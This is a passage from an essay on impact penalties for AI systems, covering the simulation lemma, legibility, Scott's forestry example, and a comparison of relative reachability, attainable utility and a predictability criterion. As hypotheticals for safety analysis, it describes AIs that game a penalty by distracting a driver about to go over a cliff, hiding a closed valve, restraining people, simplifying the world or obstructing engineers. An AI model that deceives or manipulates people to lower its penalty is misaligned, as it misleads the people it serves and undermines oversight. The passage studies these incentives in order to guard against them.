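Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this limit is too high for long plans. The proof allows the model to misplace another ε of probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. When the rewards are known, their corrected limit is:

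1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

The formula's limit on the error can't be made any lower, because in some cases the error equals it. For example, a household might think that its water supply, worth 1 point a day, will last forever, when there is actually a 1% chance each day that it fails for good. With γ at 0.9, the household expects a total of 10 but gets about 9.17 on average, and the difference is exactly the limit the formula gives.

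The table shows both limits for an ε of 0.01.

| γ | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

The same small error can therefore reduce the value achieved by about 1% of the maximum when only the next few steps matter, and by about half of the maximum when the distant future matters too. A slightly wrong model can do more harm to people making long-term plans, such as for retirement, than to people planning a few hours ahead.

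So far, the limit covers only how badly a model misjudges one plan. A person who uses the model to choose between plans can lose twice as much. The loss from choosing a plan that is not the best splits into three parts:

V(best) − V(chosen) = [V(best) − V̂(best)] + [V̂(best) − V̂(chosen)] + [V̂(chosen) − V(chosen)]

The middle part can't be above zero, because the person picked the plan with the highest value in the model. Each of the other two parts is at most 0.9, so the total loss is at most 1.8. For instance, the best plan might be worth 8 and another plan 6.2, while the model values both at 7.1, an error of 0.9 for each. The person could then choose the worse plan and lose 1.8.

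These are upper limits, and many wrong models cause no loss because the plan doesn't depend on the part that is wrong. The lemma also requires the error to be small in every state. In the house with two tanks, the closed valve makes the household's rule completely wrong in two states, so ε is 1 and even Lobel and Parr's limit allows a loss of 9 out of 10. A low average error would not help, because a plan could lead straight to the states where the rule fails. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests that better guarantees have to come from how a model learns, since better analysis can add little. For the predictability criterion, this is another reason to simulate people's actual plans, as the robot in the kitchen does, instead of relying on one number for a model's error.

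### Undoing the change or telling people

When an AI changes something, it can make a person's best available plan worse, and it can lead them to choose a plan that isn't the best. Undoing the change repairs both harms, but telling the person about it repairs only the second.

In the house, a resident who fills one of the empty tanks at random can't shower half the time, because the closed valve blocks water from tank B. If the AI tells the residents about the valve, they can always fill tank A, and the shower works every time. But if all the water comes from rain that falls into tank B, the residents will know why the tap is dry and won't plan a shower, but they still can't take one until someone reopens the valve.

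Undoing a change also helps people the AI can't reach or doesn't understand. The person in experiment C, who checked only one cupboard, was no worse off once the dishes were back. Visitors and children would have found them too. But undoing makes no sense when the change was the purpose of the task, as with a new bridge. It can also come too late. If a family has used the corner cupboard for a month, moving the dishes back makes everyone search again.

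Telling people about a side effect usually takes less effort, and it lets them keep changes they want. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* points out that an agent sometimes has to tell the user about a side effect before acting, so that the user can step in. If the agent signs someone up for an extra credit card and only then tells them, they have to cancel it.

It's harder to decide how much to tell. Several robotics projects limit what the robot mentions:

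- In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot estimates where a person thinks objects are and lists those that are too far from where the person expects them. A language model then picks out the ones that matter for the person's current activity, and the robot mentions only those.
- In *MindHelper* (2026), a robot says nothing about a false belief until the belief gets in the way of the person's task. When a man named David can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot takes it out of the refrigerator and hands it to him.
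- *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) describes a planner that lets people keep false beliefs that don't affect the task. It considers both plans in which the person asks and plans in which the robot speaks first.

Such filters spare people trivial notices, but each has a weakness. Waiting for trouble is fine when somebody is looking for an apple, but not when the floor is wet, because the first sign of trouble is a fall. A filter based on the current activity leaves people with false beliefs that may matter for the next one. A filter that passes on one relevant fact without another can do what Bob's assistant did.

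*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) deals with robots and users who disagree about the state of the world. If the robot is the one that is wrong, it could replace a user's true belief with a false one by confidently correcting them.

Telling people about changes works less well as the changes become more frequent. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that AI agents may reorganize whole stores of knowledge, which would affect what people can find in them, and may speed up innovation so much that societies struggle to adapt. This is the kitchen cupboard problem on a much larger scale, where nobody could read a notice about every item that had moved.

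### Why protecting beliefs rewards deceit

The AI could also leave the world changed but keep people's beliefs as they were, which might seem to satisfy a rule against disturbing people's models. Klassen and colleagues warn that AI systems that try to guide people's mental states could become oppressive. They give the example of a news app that censors bad news to avoid upsetting its readers.

Wentworth's comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* explains why a penalty could encourage this. People choose actions to maximize E[u(X)], the value they expect, where X is the variables in their own model of the world. Some of these variables may not correspond to anything real. For example, a person who believes in ghosts may care how happy the ghosts are.

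Suppose people want ghosts to be happy, and a designer wants an AI to preserve people's ability to get what they want. If the AI preserves E[u(X)], it protects how well people think they can do. It can then avoid the penalty by making sure people can always do something that convinces them the ghosts are happy. Wentworth concludes that this leads directly to deceit. The alternative is to preserve u(X) itself, but it isn't clear what that means when there are no ghosts.

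Turner replied with an example that doesn't involve ghosts. A smart AI notices that a person is about to drive off a cliff. If the person keeps thinking, they will realize this and lower their estimate of how well they can do, so the AI has a reason to distract them.

In a made-up example, the driver expects a trip worth 10, but the cliff will make it worth 0. If the AI warns the driver, the driver turns around and takes another trip worth 6. A penalty on drops in the driver's expectations subtracts 4 points from the AI's score for the warning and nothing for the distraction. In the terms of the simulation lemma, the penalty protects V̂, the value according to the driver's model, when it should protect V, the true value.

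Turner agreed that the formal definitions were not yet good enough to use as an explicit objective. Attainable utility preservation tries to avoid the problem by penalizing an AI for behavior that would catastrophically disempower people, without requiring the AI to estimate what those people expect.

The reward in the kitchen experiments avoids the simplest form of this mistake. V(h, s) predicts what the person will do from their observations, but calculates what they get from the real state. The distracted driver gets 0, so the distraction counts as a large loss. The predictability criterion avoids the mistake similarly, by comparing the driver's prediction with what the simulation shows would really happen. Neither solves the problem of the ghosts. An evaluator can test the rule "if I light a candle, the noises stop", because noises are real events, but can't test "if I light a candle,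 the ghosts are happy".

The protection also depends on how the evaluator measures error. Asking people how often their plans surprise them would be much easier than simulating a city, but people report only the failures they notice, so an AI could improve its score by keeping them from noticing. Their false beliefs could last indefinitely. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) gives a mathematical model of people who act on their beliefs about causes and learn from the results. In one of its examples, a person stays deluded forever because the results of her actions always match her false beliefs. The same could happen to a household that always fills tank A and never finds out that the valve on tank B is closed. An AI could hide the closed valve just by keeping tank A full, and the household would discover the problem when tank A leaked.

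However, withholding information is not always deception. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI assistant that has exactly the same goals as the person it helps. The paper defines interference as showing the person less than the assistant could have shown while having the same effect on the world. It proves that even the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere. Hiding one thing may be the assistant's only way to signal another that the person can't see. The assistant may also hide information to learn what the person prefers, but this reason no longer applies if the person can tell it directly. And if people make more mistakes when they see every detail, the assistant may leave some out to make the decision easier.

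Emmons and colleagues also prove that a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, which means that things the person considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. The person becomes less certain but isn't misled. In experiment E, someone who knew that the robot closes cupboards containing expired food would treat a closed door as a possible warning. Someone who didn't know this would see an ordinary closed door. An AI that withholds details can therefore avoid misleading people only if they know when it withholds them, and in most cases somebody would have to tell them.

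## Legibility, and the incentive to simplify the world

People learn how a robot behaves mostly by watching it, so roboticists have studied how to make its behavior easy to read, a property they call legibility. Political theorists use the same word for how easily a government can read a society. Governments have often made societies easier to read by simplifying them, sometimes with terrible results. An AI that loses points whenever people's models fail could also have a reason to simplify the world.

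### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people tend to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly and confidently work it out.

Suppose a robot reaches for a green object close to a red one. The direct path is the predictable one, but at first its hand could be heading for either object. If the hand swings out to the side, away from the red object, an observer can tell sooner which one it is reaching for. However, someone who already knew the goal would not expect the detour.

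Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give formulas for both properties. They assume that the observer expects the robot to keep some cost low, such as the length of its path. If C is the cost of the whole path, then:

Predictability = exp(−C)

The cheapest path is therefore the most predictable. To infer the goal, the observer works out how much longer the trip to each object would be, given the path so far, than the best possible trip to that object. If both goals seemed equally likely at the start, the probability of a goal G is:

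P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−extra cost of reaching G this way)

Legibility is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G*, during the motion:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is largest at the beginning, so a path scores well if it gives away the goal early.

In an invented example, both objects are 10 units from where the hand starts. On the direct path, the hand has traveled 4 units and is 6 from the green object and 6.5 from the red one. Continuing to the green object would add nothing to the shortest distance, and continuing to the red one would add 0.5 units, so the observer gives the green object a probability of 62%. On the path that swings outward, the hand has traveled 4.5 units and is 6.2 from the green object and 7.7 from the red one. The added distances are now 0.7 and 2.2 units, and the probability rises to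 82%. But the whole path to the green object is 10.7 units long instead of 10, which halves its predictability score.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested this on 432 people, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched a video, and rated how well the two paths matched from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the direct path 0.8 points higher than the outward path. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewards fast, correct answers, the outward path got 6.75 and the direct path 5.73, while random guessing would get about 2.5. The conflict is therefore real, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in each measure.

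With HERB, people did not find the direct path more predictable. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to move and got five different answers. One expected it to move one joint at a time, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. An evaluator who wants to protect people's models has the same problem, because a reasonable guess about what people expect can be wrong for most of them.

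Exaggerating the motion also helped only up to a point. In a further study with 297 usable responses, the dot's path became more legible as it strayed further from the direct one, until the benefit leveled off. When 90 other people watched only the first half of the motion, those who saw the most exaggerated path were more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object. A robot's motion therefore has to stay fairly predictable for people to infer its goal.

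### Changing the surroundings

A robot sometimes can't behave as people expect, or can do so only very inefficiently. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot waiter that can't pass between two tables. The customers don't know this and wonder why it goes the long way around. If the owner puts up two barriers, the customers expect the detour.

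Kulkarni and colleagues weigh the cost of building such barriers against people's surprise and the robot's own effort. They assume surprise wears off, so each visit counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and ten visits count as much as 6.5 first visits. In their restaurant, the barriers were worth building for ten visits but not for one.

They also tested the method on three standard planning puzzles, with assumed human models instead of real people. When each task came up once, design changes reduced a measure of surprise by 29% to 85% on average. In two of the puzzles, the robot had to follow new rules, and its plans became 8% to 10% longer. In the third, the changes only corrected a false belief that the robot could move diagonally, and its plans stayed the same length.

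A robot can also change the surroundings to make people easier to predict. *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Tung and Roncone, 2024) describes a robot that shares a table of colored cubes with a person and must predict which cube the person is reaching for. Before they start, an algorithm rearranges the cubes and adds virtual barriers, which the person sees through a headset and must reach around. The person can still choose any cube.

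In a study with 12 people, this reduced the variance of their hand positions by 61%. The robot predicted correctly about 90% of the time after training on half the available data. In a separate cooking game with 20 players, a redesigned kitchen also made goals easier to predict at most stages of a movement. Tung and Roncone did not measure how people experienced working in these spaces, and they suggest studying whether complicated layouts are mentally tiring.

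In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) have the user change the robot's environment. If a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, the user can cover the rug with a protective sheet. Their method accepts a change only if the robot can still do its job well enough and the side effects get no worse. In simulations, watching at most five of the robot's trips was enough to find a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's route. About 74% of 180 survey respondents said they would be willing to lay down such a sheet. This works for harms that the user notices and can tolerate a few times.

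In all these cases, the changes are small and someone can easily reverse them. Governments have done the same thing to whole landscapes.

### The forest that matched the tables

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argues that early modern governments knew very little about the people they ruled. To tax and conscript them, officials introduced permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers. Scott compares these records to abridged maps that show only what interests the official. But a land register that has the force of law also changes who owns what, because it leaves out local customs that don't fit its categories.

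His main example is forestry in Prussia and Saxony in the late 18th century, when officials feared a shortage of wood. They had been dividing each forest into equal plots, one for each year the trees took to grow, and cutting one plot a year. But plots of the same size held very different amounts of valuable timber, so the officials couldn't plan their revenue.

Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at a more precise count. His assistants walked side by side through a sample plot and marked every tree with a nail, using a different color for each of five sizes. Subtracting the leftover nails of each color from the starting number gave the number of trees of that size. Mathematicians then calculated how much wood a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, of each size contained, and checked their results against real trees. Foresters could use the resulting tables to estimate a forest's timber,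 growth and revenue.

After improving their model of the forest, the foresters changed the forest to fit it. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species (often to one), and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. The new forest was much easier to measure, and crews with little training could manage it by following a few rules.

For a long time it was a great success. The first crop of Norway spruce, which might take 80 years to mature, was so profitable that few foresters went back to mixed forest. The wood supply recovered, and the method spread to France, the United States and British India. But peasants immediately lost the grazing, food, medicines and materials that the old forest had given them, none of which the tables recorded.

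The timber began to suffer with the second crop. Scott quotes an estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20% to 30%. The first crop had grown well partly because of the soil the old forest had built up. Foresters had cleared away the underbrush and dead wood, which had enriched the soil and sheltered many insects, birds and mammals that helped maintain it. Trees of the same age were also more likely to fall together in a storm, and pests that specialized in spruce multiplied. In response, foresters put up nest boxes, reintroduced spiders and raised ant colonies, which schoolchildren looked after, but they kept planting a single species.

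Spruce plantations are still vulnerable. Science's *Forest Fight* describes a couple in eastern Germany who owned nearly 500 hectares of forest, including neat stands of spruce. A storm felled many of the trees in January 2018, a record drought weakened others over the next three years, and bark beetles spread from the dead trees to the living ones. The drought would have harmed a mixed forest too, so the plantation's simplicity only partly explains the damage.

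A test of the foresters' model during the first 80 years would have shown its error falling. It could have detected the problem only if it had run much longer or included the peasants' models.

### Scott's critics

Scott calls the forest a metaphor and acknowledges that the foresters never fully achieved their plan. Villagers kept grazing animals and taking firewood, and many foresters were less rigid in practice than their theories suggest. Scott may also be misleading when he writes that the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, entered German to describe the worst failures. In *„Lamettasyndrom“ und „Säuresteppe“*, Schäfer (2011) studies a debate among forest scientists under that name, which ran from 1979 to 2007. Much of the alarm at the time was about air pollution, so the word is weak evidence for what single-species planting did.

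A broader objection is that simplification has also done a lot of good. Cato Unbound, an online magazine that hosted a debate about the book in 2010, raises the possibility that state standardization helped the Industrial Revolution. Scott might not disagree, since he considers simplified records essential to modern welfare and freedom. He thinks they lead to full-scale disaster only when combined with an overconfident faith in planning, an authoritarian state, and a society too weak to resist.

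The economist Brad DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, admires Scott's book but thinks Scott fails to acknowledge how much he shares with the Austrian school of economics. Friedrich Hayek, a member of that school, argued that central planners can't gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, but market prices can make use of it. Scott thinks markets also destroy variety when doing so is profitable, which DeLong considers a mistake. Farrell (2007), in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, replies that Scott has good reasons for disagreeing with Hayek but should have developed them further. *Markets and Metis* also finds that Scott and Hayek both worried about lost knowledge but disagreed about whether markets protect it.

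This dispute matters for the predictability criterion because many AIs will work for companies. If Scott is right about markets, an AI could simplify people's surroundings on a large scale without any government ordering it to. Competition might limit the damage if Hayek is right, but only where people can switch to another company.

### Less variety and less change

A model's error falls if the model gets better or if the world becomes more like the model. Beckmann's nails improved the model, while planting spruce in rows made the forest more like it. If a designer simply subtracted people's total model error from an AI's reward, the AI would gain just as much either way.

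The penalty formula constructed earlier is stricter because it counts only increases in error over the baseline, so an AI gains nothing by making the world simpler than it would have been. But the AI's task will often increase the error, and the AI can then simplify the world to offset that increase.

Suppose a company runs 80 buses during the day, of which 5% are late, and 20 in the evening, of which 30% are late. Ten of the 100 buses are late, so the timetable is wrong 10% of the time. The company's AI then saves money on maintenance, which makes 10% of the daytime buses late. The timetable's error rises to 14%, so the penalty is 0.04. If the AI also cancels the evening buses and prints a new timetable, 8 of the remaining 80 buses are late. The error returns to 10%, and the penalty is zero once passengers have learned the new times.

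The designer could count daytime and evening trips separately. The AI would then be penalized for daytime delays whatever it did in the evening, so it would have no reason to cancel evening buses to offset them. But if it had another reason to cancel them, such as saving fuel, the penalty would not stop it, because passengers would correctly expect no bus. Testing the old timetable forever would penalize the cancellation, but it would also penalize every improvement to the timetable. A separate penalty for lost options works better, because passengers would lose the option of taking a bus home at night.

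An AI could also keep people's models accurate by stopping anything new from happening. The baseline prevents the simplest version of this, because the AI gains nothing by stopping a tram that a town would have built anyway. If the baseline were the starting state, the AI would have a reason to interfere, like the agents that knocked the sushi off the belt.

The baseline doesn't help when the change follows from the AI's own work. Suppose an AI invents a cheap battery, and engineers want to use it to build machines that will upset many people's plans. None of this would have happened without the AI, so the whole increase in error counts against it. The AI can reduce its penalty by obstructing the engineers. Protecting more models makes the problem worse, because the machines will make more of them inaccurate.

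A penalty for lost options may not help either. The engineers wouldn't have had the battery under the inaction baseline, so that baseline counts no loss when the AI stops them from using it. The stepwise baseline would count the loss, because by then the engineers already have the battery, but it gives an agent no reason to close a door it has left open. The AI therefore still has an incentive to block the results of its own work unless the designer accepts that fault or finds a better baseline.

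### Restraining people

Many plans fail because of what other people do. An AI that runs a city could make travel times more predictable by preventing protests, street parties and last-minute trips. Holtman noted a similar incentive in agents penalized for uncertain outcomes.

Because the formula counts only increases in error over a baseline in which people are free, the AI gets no direct reward for restraining them. It could still use restraint to offset errors it causes elsewhere. Including more people's models helps, because restrained people have plans too. If a woman expects to be able to reach her sister's house at any time, she will be wrong during a curfew. But once she learns about the curfew, she stops expecting to get there, and her model is accurate again. A penalty for lost options would still count the harm, provided it measured her options instead of the AI's.

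The AI could also keep people's models accurate by influencing people so that they rarely use most of their options, even though every option stays open. For example, it could make one routine so convenient that nearly everyone follows it.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) offers a measure of what would be missing, namely how much a person's behavior reveals about their goal. If a person could have any of 100 equally likely goals, and each led to different behavior, an observer could learn up to 6.6 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If the 100 goals led to only two kinds of behavior, the observer could learn at most one bit. In Dragan and Srinivasa's terms, the person would be predictable but not legible, because an observer could easily predict their behavior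 but would have trouble telling which goal they had.

An evaluator could treat a drop in the variety of people's behavior as a warning sign, but rewarding an AI for increasing that variety would be risky. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) studies how a leader can choose incentives that make agents of different hidden types behave differently, so that the leader can tell them apart. An AI rewarded for variety might likewise provoke people into revealing how they differ. A drop in variety can also be harmless, as when all drivers stop at red lights. None of the proposed remedies reliably distinguishes a useful habit from one that an AI has encouraged to make people easier to manage.

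### Ruin that is easy to predict

Kulkarni and colleagues point out that a robot in a cage behaves exactly as everyone expects. So their objective includes the cost of the robot's plan, which is infinite if the robot can't reach its goal. The same problem arises when an AI ruins something people need.

Suppose the AI in the house with two water tanks drills a hole in the bottom of each one. The gauge then always shows zero and the tap is always dry, as the household's rule predicts. Because the rule never fails, a criterion that counts only increases in its error finds none. The baseline includes a working water supply, but the criterion compares the rule's error in the two worlds, not the amount of water.

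Protecting more models detects the damage for a while. The household also expects the gauge to rise by one when someone pours in one unit, and that expectation is now wrong. If the household takes two days to learn that the tanks no longer hold water, the AI receives a penalty for two days. After that, everyone's expectations are correct, and the remaining years without water add nothing to the penalty.

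An evaluator could also make the ruin look better by choosing the wrong weights. If the evaluator weights each plan by how often people carry it out, plans that need water will soon count for almost nothing, because people will have given up on them. The weights should come from the baseline, where people still take showers.

A penalty for lost options deals with this case directly, as long as it measures the household's options, because the household could make the tap run under the baseline and now it can't.

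This penalty adds another weight to choose, and a poor choice can bring the problem back. When the tasks in one of Kulkarni and colleagues' puzzles came up only a few times, the best solution made changes to reduce people's surprise. Over 50 rounds it made none, because the robot's extra work added up while people's surprise faded. An AI that gives too little weight to lost options could make the opposite trade, accepting a lasting loss to avoid brief surprise.

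### Cruder models and forgotten skills

People's expectations can also become so vague that they are hard to disappoint. A passenger who expects only that a bus will come eventually is almost never wrong. The bus company's AI could encourage such vague expectations by replacing the timetable in its app with a message that buses run often.

The remedy is to protect models at several levels of detail, and to choose them from the baseline, where passengers still use the timetable. Suppose irregular dispatching raises the timetable's failure rate from 5% to 60%, but raises the failure rate of "a bus comes within half an hour" only from 1% to 2%. The penalty is 0.01 if only the vaguer model is protected, but 0.56 if both are protected with a weight of 1 each. The drawback is that the AI may also have to protect details that people would have been happy to stop tracking.

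But this protects only the timetable's accuracy, and people could still lose the ability to use it. Suppose the buses keep running exactly as printed while the app plans everyone's trips. After a few years, hardly anyone can read a timetable. The penalty is zero because the timetable is still accurate, even though passengers have lost the model the penalty was meant to protect. A penalty for lost options would register this loss only if it included a test of what happens when the app stops working.

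Scott worries most about unwritten knowledge, which he calls *mētis*, a Greek word for skill that comes only from practical experience. When workers protest by following the official rules exactly, production can almost stop, because the rules leave out most of what workers normally do to keep it going. An evaluator who drew up a list of models from manuals and timetables would leave out the same knowledge. If an AI took over the work, the skill could disappear within a generation without making any listed model less accurate.

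## The criteria compared on the same cases

An AI can satisfy the predictability criterion and still do great harm, but relative reachability and attainable utility also have gaps. Applying all three penalties to the same cases shows where their results differ.

The comparison is easier because the penalties have the same form. Krakovna and colleagues call relative reachability and attainable utility "value-difference measures" and write both as:

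Penalty = Σ w_x × f(V_x(baseline) − V_x(now))

Each x is something that might be worth protecting, V_x is how well it is doing, and w_x is its weight. The function f determines whether gains count as well as losses. In relative reachability, x is a state and V_x is how easily the agent can reach it. In attainable utility, x is a goal and V_x is how well the agent could achieve it. The formula constructed earlier for the predictability criterion also fits, with a person's model as x and the negative of the model's error as V_x.

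### Six cases

The table uses the versions of relative reachability and the predictability criterion that count only losses, and the version of attainable utility that also counts gains. The second column is a judgment about what most people would want.

| What the AI does | Penalty people would want | Relative reachability | Attainable utility | Predictability criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a vase | Some | High | High | About zero |
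| Closes the valve on tank B without telling anyone | Some | At most 0.01 | About 0.01 at most | 0.22 |
| Unforeseeably changes next year's weather | None | Zero or very high, depending on how states are described | About zero for ordinary goals | Zero |
| Gathers resources on a published schedule | High | Zero | High | About zero |
| Develops a vaccine that makes old epidemic forecasts wrong | None | High | Some, because gains count | High until forecasters adjust |
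| Replaces a forest with a bare plain | High | High | High | High at first, then about zero |

The weather case tests whether a penalty ignores effects that nobody could foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) describes the butterfly effect by comparing two worlds that are identical except for one butterfly. Impact measures also compare two worlds, so they could easily penalize an AI for every storm that results from switching on a fan.

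Running a fan can change the weather on particular days next year without changing the climate. If a state included the position of every air molecule, and the AI could predict them all, relative reachability would be close to its highest possible value, because almost none of the exact states reachable under the baseline would still be reachable. It would be about zero if a state included only the average climate. Attainable utility has the same problem with goals about molecules, but not with a goal such as a good harvest, because the AI can't foresee whether its fan will help or hurt the crops. The predictability criterion ignores the change because nobody plans around the weather on a particular day next year. People do rely on July being warmer than January in the northern hemisphere. An AI that cooled a data center by starting an ice age would damage rules of this kind, and all three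 measures could detect that.

In the published-schedule case, an AI buys a warehouse every Monday and announces the address a month ahead. Relative reachability gives no penalty, because the AI can reach more states than before. If each warehouse makes the AI 10% better at every auxiliary goal, attainable utility subtracts 0.1λ for each purchase. The predictability criterion gives a very small penalty, because a rule such as "storage space is easy to rent" may fail, but people who read the schedule can adjust in advance. This is a serious gap in the predictability criterion, since an AI that gathers enough resources may later be able to do whatever it likes.

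The vaccine has the opposite problem. Suppose cases double every week, so forecasters expect 100 cases to become 800 in three weeks. The AI's vaccine completely protects 60% of the population, and each infected person now infects an average of 0.8 others instead of two. After three weeks there are about 51 cases, so the forecast is almost 16 times too high. But forecasters whose model includes the number of immune people can correct their forecast just by updating that number. The penalty therefore depends on how crude the forecasters' models are, which has nothing to do with whether the vaccine is good.

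The other two measures also penalize the vaccine. If immunity is permanent, the AI can no longer reach a state where the vaccinated people are unprotected. Healthier people may also be able to do more for the AI, which attainable utility counts as a gain in the AI's abilities.

If the forest is replaced, an evaluator has to decide how to score rules about something that no longer exists. Villagers may know that mushrooms come up under the beeches after rain, but nobody can test this once the beeches are gone. An evaluator who drops untestable rules will find no error. One who tests the plan "go to the forest and pick mushrooms" will find an error, but only until the villagers hear that the forest is gone.

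Relative reachability counts the forest as lost even if it could grow back. With one step per day and a discount factor γ of 0.99, a state that takes ten years to restore has a reachability of about 10^−16.

Attainable utility does best by the standard in the second column, since it goes clearly wrong only on the valve and the vaccine. That is weak evidence in its favor, because another six cases could easily give a different result. In the comments on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Daniel Filan suggested that researchers start from situations where an AI might do harm and look for what they have in common. Turner replied that people who start this way tend to mix different concerns. In the warehouse case, for example, someone might want a penalty because buying the warehouses has a large impact, or only because an AI that buys them is likely to be dangerous.

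### The valve in numbers

To compare the valve and the vase fairly, suppose the house with two tanks also contains a vase. There are nine combinations of water levels in the tanks, two positions for the valve and two conditions for the vase, which makes 36 states. In one step, the AI can add or remove a unit of water, turn the valve or break the vase. At the start, tank A is empty, tank B is full, the valve is open and the vase is whole.

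If the AI closes the valve, it can reopen it in one step and then go anywhere it could have gone before. No state is more than one step further away than under the baseline, so for every state x:

R(now; x) ≥ γ × R(baseline; x)

The loss for each state is therefore at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99, the value Krakovna and colleagues used for discounted reachability. The average loss over all 36 states is about 0.005, because the states with a closed valve have become easier to reach and gains count as zero. If γ is 1, the penalty is zero. Breaking the vase puts 18 states permanently out of reach, and the penalty is about 0.49 when γ is 0.99.

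For attainable utility, suppose the two auxiliary goals are to keep the tap running and to keep the vase whole. Each gives a reward of 1 per step, so with γ at 0.99 each is worth 100 if the AI does nothing, and the penalty is scaled by their sum, 200. After the valve is closed, an agent that knows it is closed loses one step of running water and can still get 99. With λ at 1, the penalty for closing the valve is therefore 1/200, or 0.005. Breaking the vase reduces the value of the vase goal from 100 to zero, for a penalty of 0.5.

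| Measure | Breaking the vase | Closing the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | 0.49 | 0.005 |
| Attainable utility | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Increase in the error of the household's rule | 0 | 2/9, or 0.22 |

The rows use different units, so 0.22 isn't directly comparable with 0.005. Even within attainable utility, the size of the numbers is partly arbitrary. Turner and colleagues proved in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) that adding a constant to every auxiliary reward doesn't change the penalty before scaling. But it can change the scale. If both goals gave an extra point at every step whatever happened, the scale would double and the penalties would halve to 0.25 and 0.0025.

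The ratio within each row is more informative. Both measures of lost options count the vase 100 times as much as the valve, while the household's rule fails only because of the valve. Changing μ can't remove this disagreement, because μ multiplies both numbers in each row equally.

The measures disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about what people know. Reachability and attainable utility both assume the best possible policy, which goes straight to the valve, but the residents don't think about the valve at all. If they took 20 steps to find and reopen it, the upper limit on the lost reachability would be 1 − 0.99^20, or 0.18, which is about 18 times the limit under the best policy.

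These numbers don't show that closing the valve is worse than breaking the vase, because a resident who learns about the valve can reopen it in a moment but can't get the vase back. The 2/9 also depends on giving equal weight to all nine ways of filling the tanks.

The small penalty for the valve isn't always right either. Krakovna and colleagues note that discounted reachability accounts for the time it takes to reach a state but not for other drawbacks of reaching it. If reopening the valve took one step but ruined the garden, the limit would still be 0.01.

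### Turner's argument and the best reply

Turner's argument against comparing world states also applies to measures based on an ontology, a view of what the world is made of. The predictability criterion might seem to be such a measure, since it takes its variables from people's simplified models.

Turner asks readers to imagine getting a $20,000 bonus while having no idea what anything is made of. The bonus would feel as important as usual. If people's sense of impact depended on their ontology, losing that ontology should have left them unsure how much the bonus mattered.

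A crisis about ontology may change people's sense of impact. For example, a person who studies physics and concludes that love can't exist, because there are only particles, may no longer know what is a big deal. Turner remembers feeling this uncertainty during such a crisis, and it went away when the crisis ended. Turner thinks this happens because people in this situation don't know what there is to want. This counts against the idea that people's sense of impact depends on the state of the world in the same way under every ontology, since the crisis should then leave that sense unchanged.

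Turner also gives the example of stars that nobody can ever reach. Jumbling them would change the state of the world enormously but wouldn't matter to anyone. Turner concludes that objects and states matter only because of what they mean to people. A designer could weight each state by how much people care about reaching it, but Turner considers this a more roundabout version of the attainable utility theory.

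Much of this evidence is introspective, and one person's crisis can't show how impact feels to everyone. A commenter also objected to the example of the stars, arguing that a useful agent's picture of the world already gives little weight to air molecules and a lot to people, so jumbling the stars would hardly change it. The predictability criterion has a similar advantage over a comparison of exact states, because people's models already leave out most of what doesn't affect them.

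Still, Turner is probably right that impact on people is a change in what they can achieve. The best reply for the predictability criterion is to agree and add that people achieve things by planning with the models they have. Turner's own example of lost keys supports this. Suppose the keys are in the garden shed. Anyone who knows this can fetch them in a few steps, so under the best possible policy the owner has lost almost nothing. But the owner is locked out because they don't know where to look.

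Kaj Sotala, another commenter, explained that people's concepts serve their goals by grouping states according to what people can do from them. A pile of money fifty steps away counts as "within reach" whether it is in front of a person, behind them or to either side, because they can walk over and pick it up. If the money is on the moon, it is already out of reach, so moving it to another star system changes nothing for that person.

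Sotala also noted that the law once gave landowners the space above their land without limit. This did no harm until the invention of airplanes, when people revised the concept of ownership to make air travel practical. The example shows that new technology can make a useful concept fail, and that people judge a new concept by whether it helps them get what they want.

The reply weakens the case for the criterion. If models matter because people use them to achieve things, a rule that stops holding should count only if someone is worse off as a result, and ruined water tanks should count even though the household's rule still holds. The reply therefore supports measuring what people achieve when they plan with their models, which depends only partly on how accurate the models are.

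### Averaging over many goals

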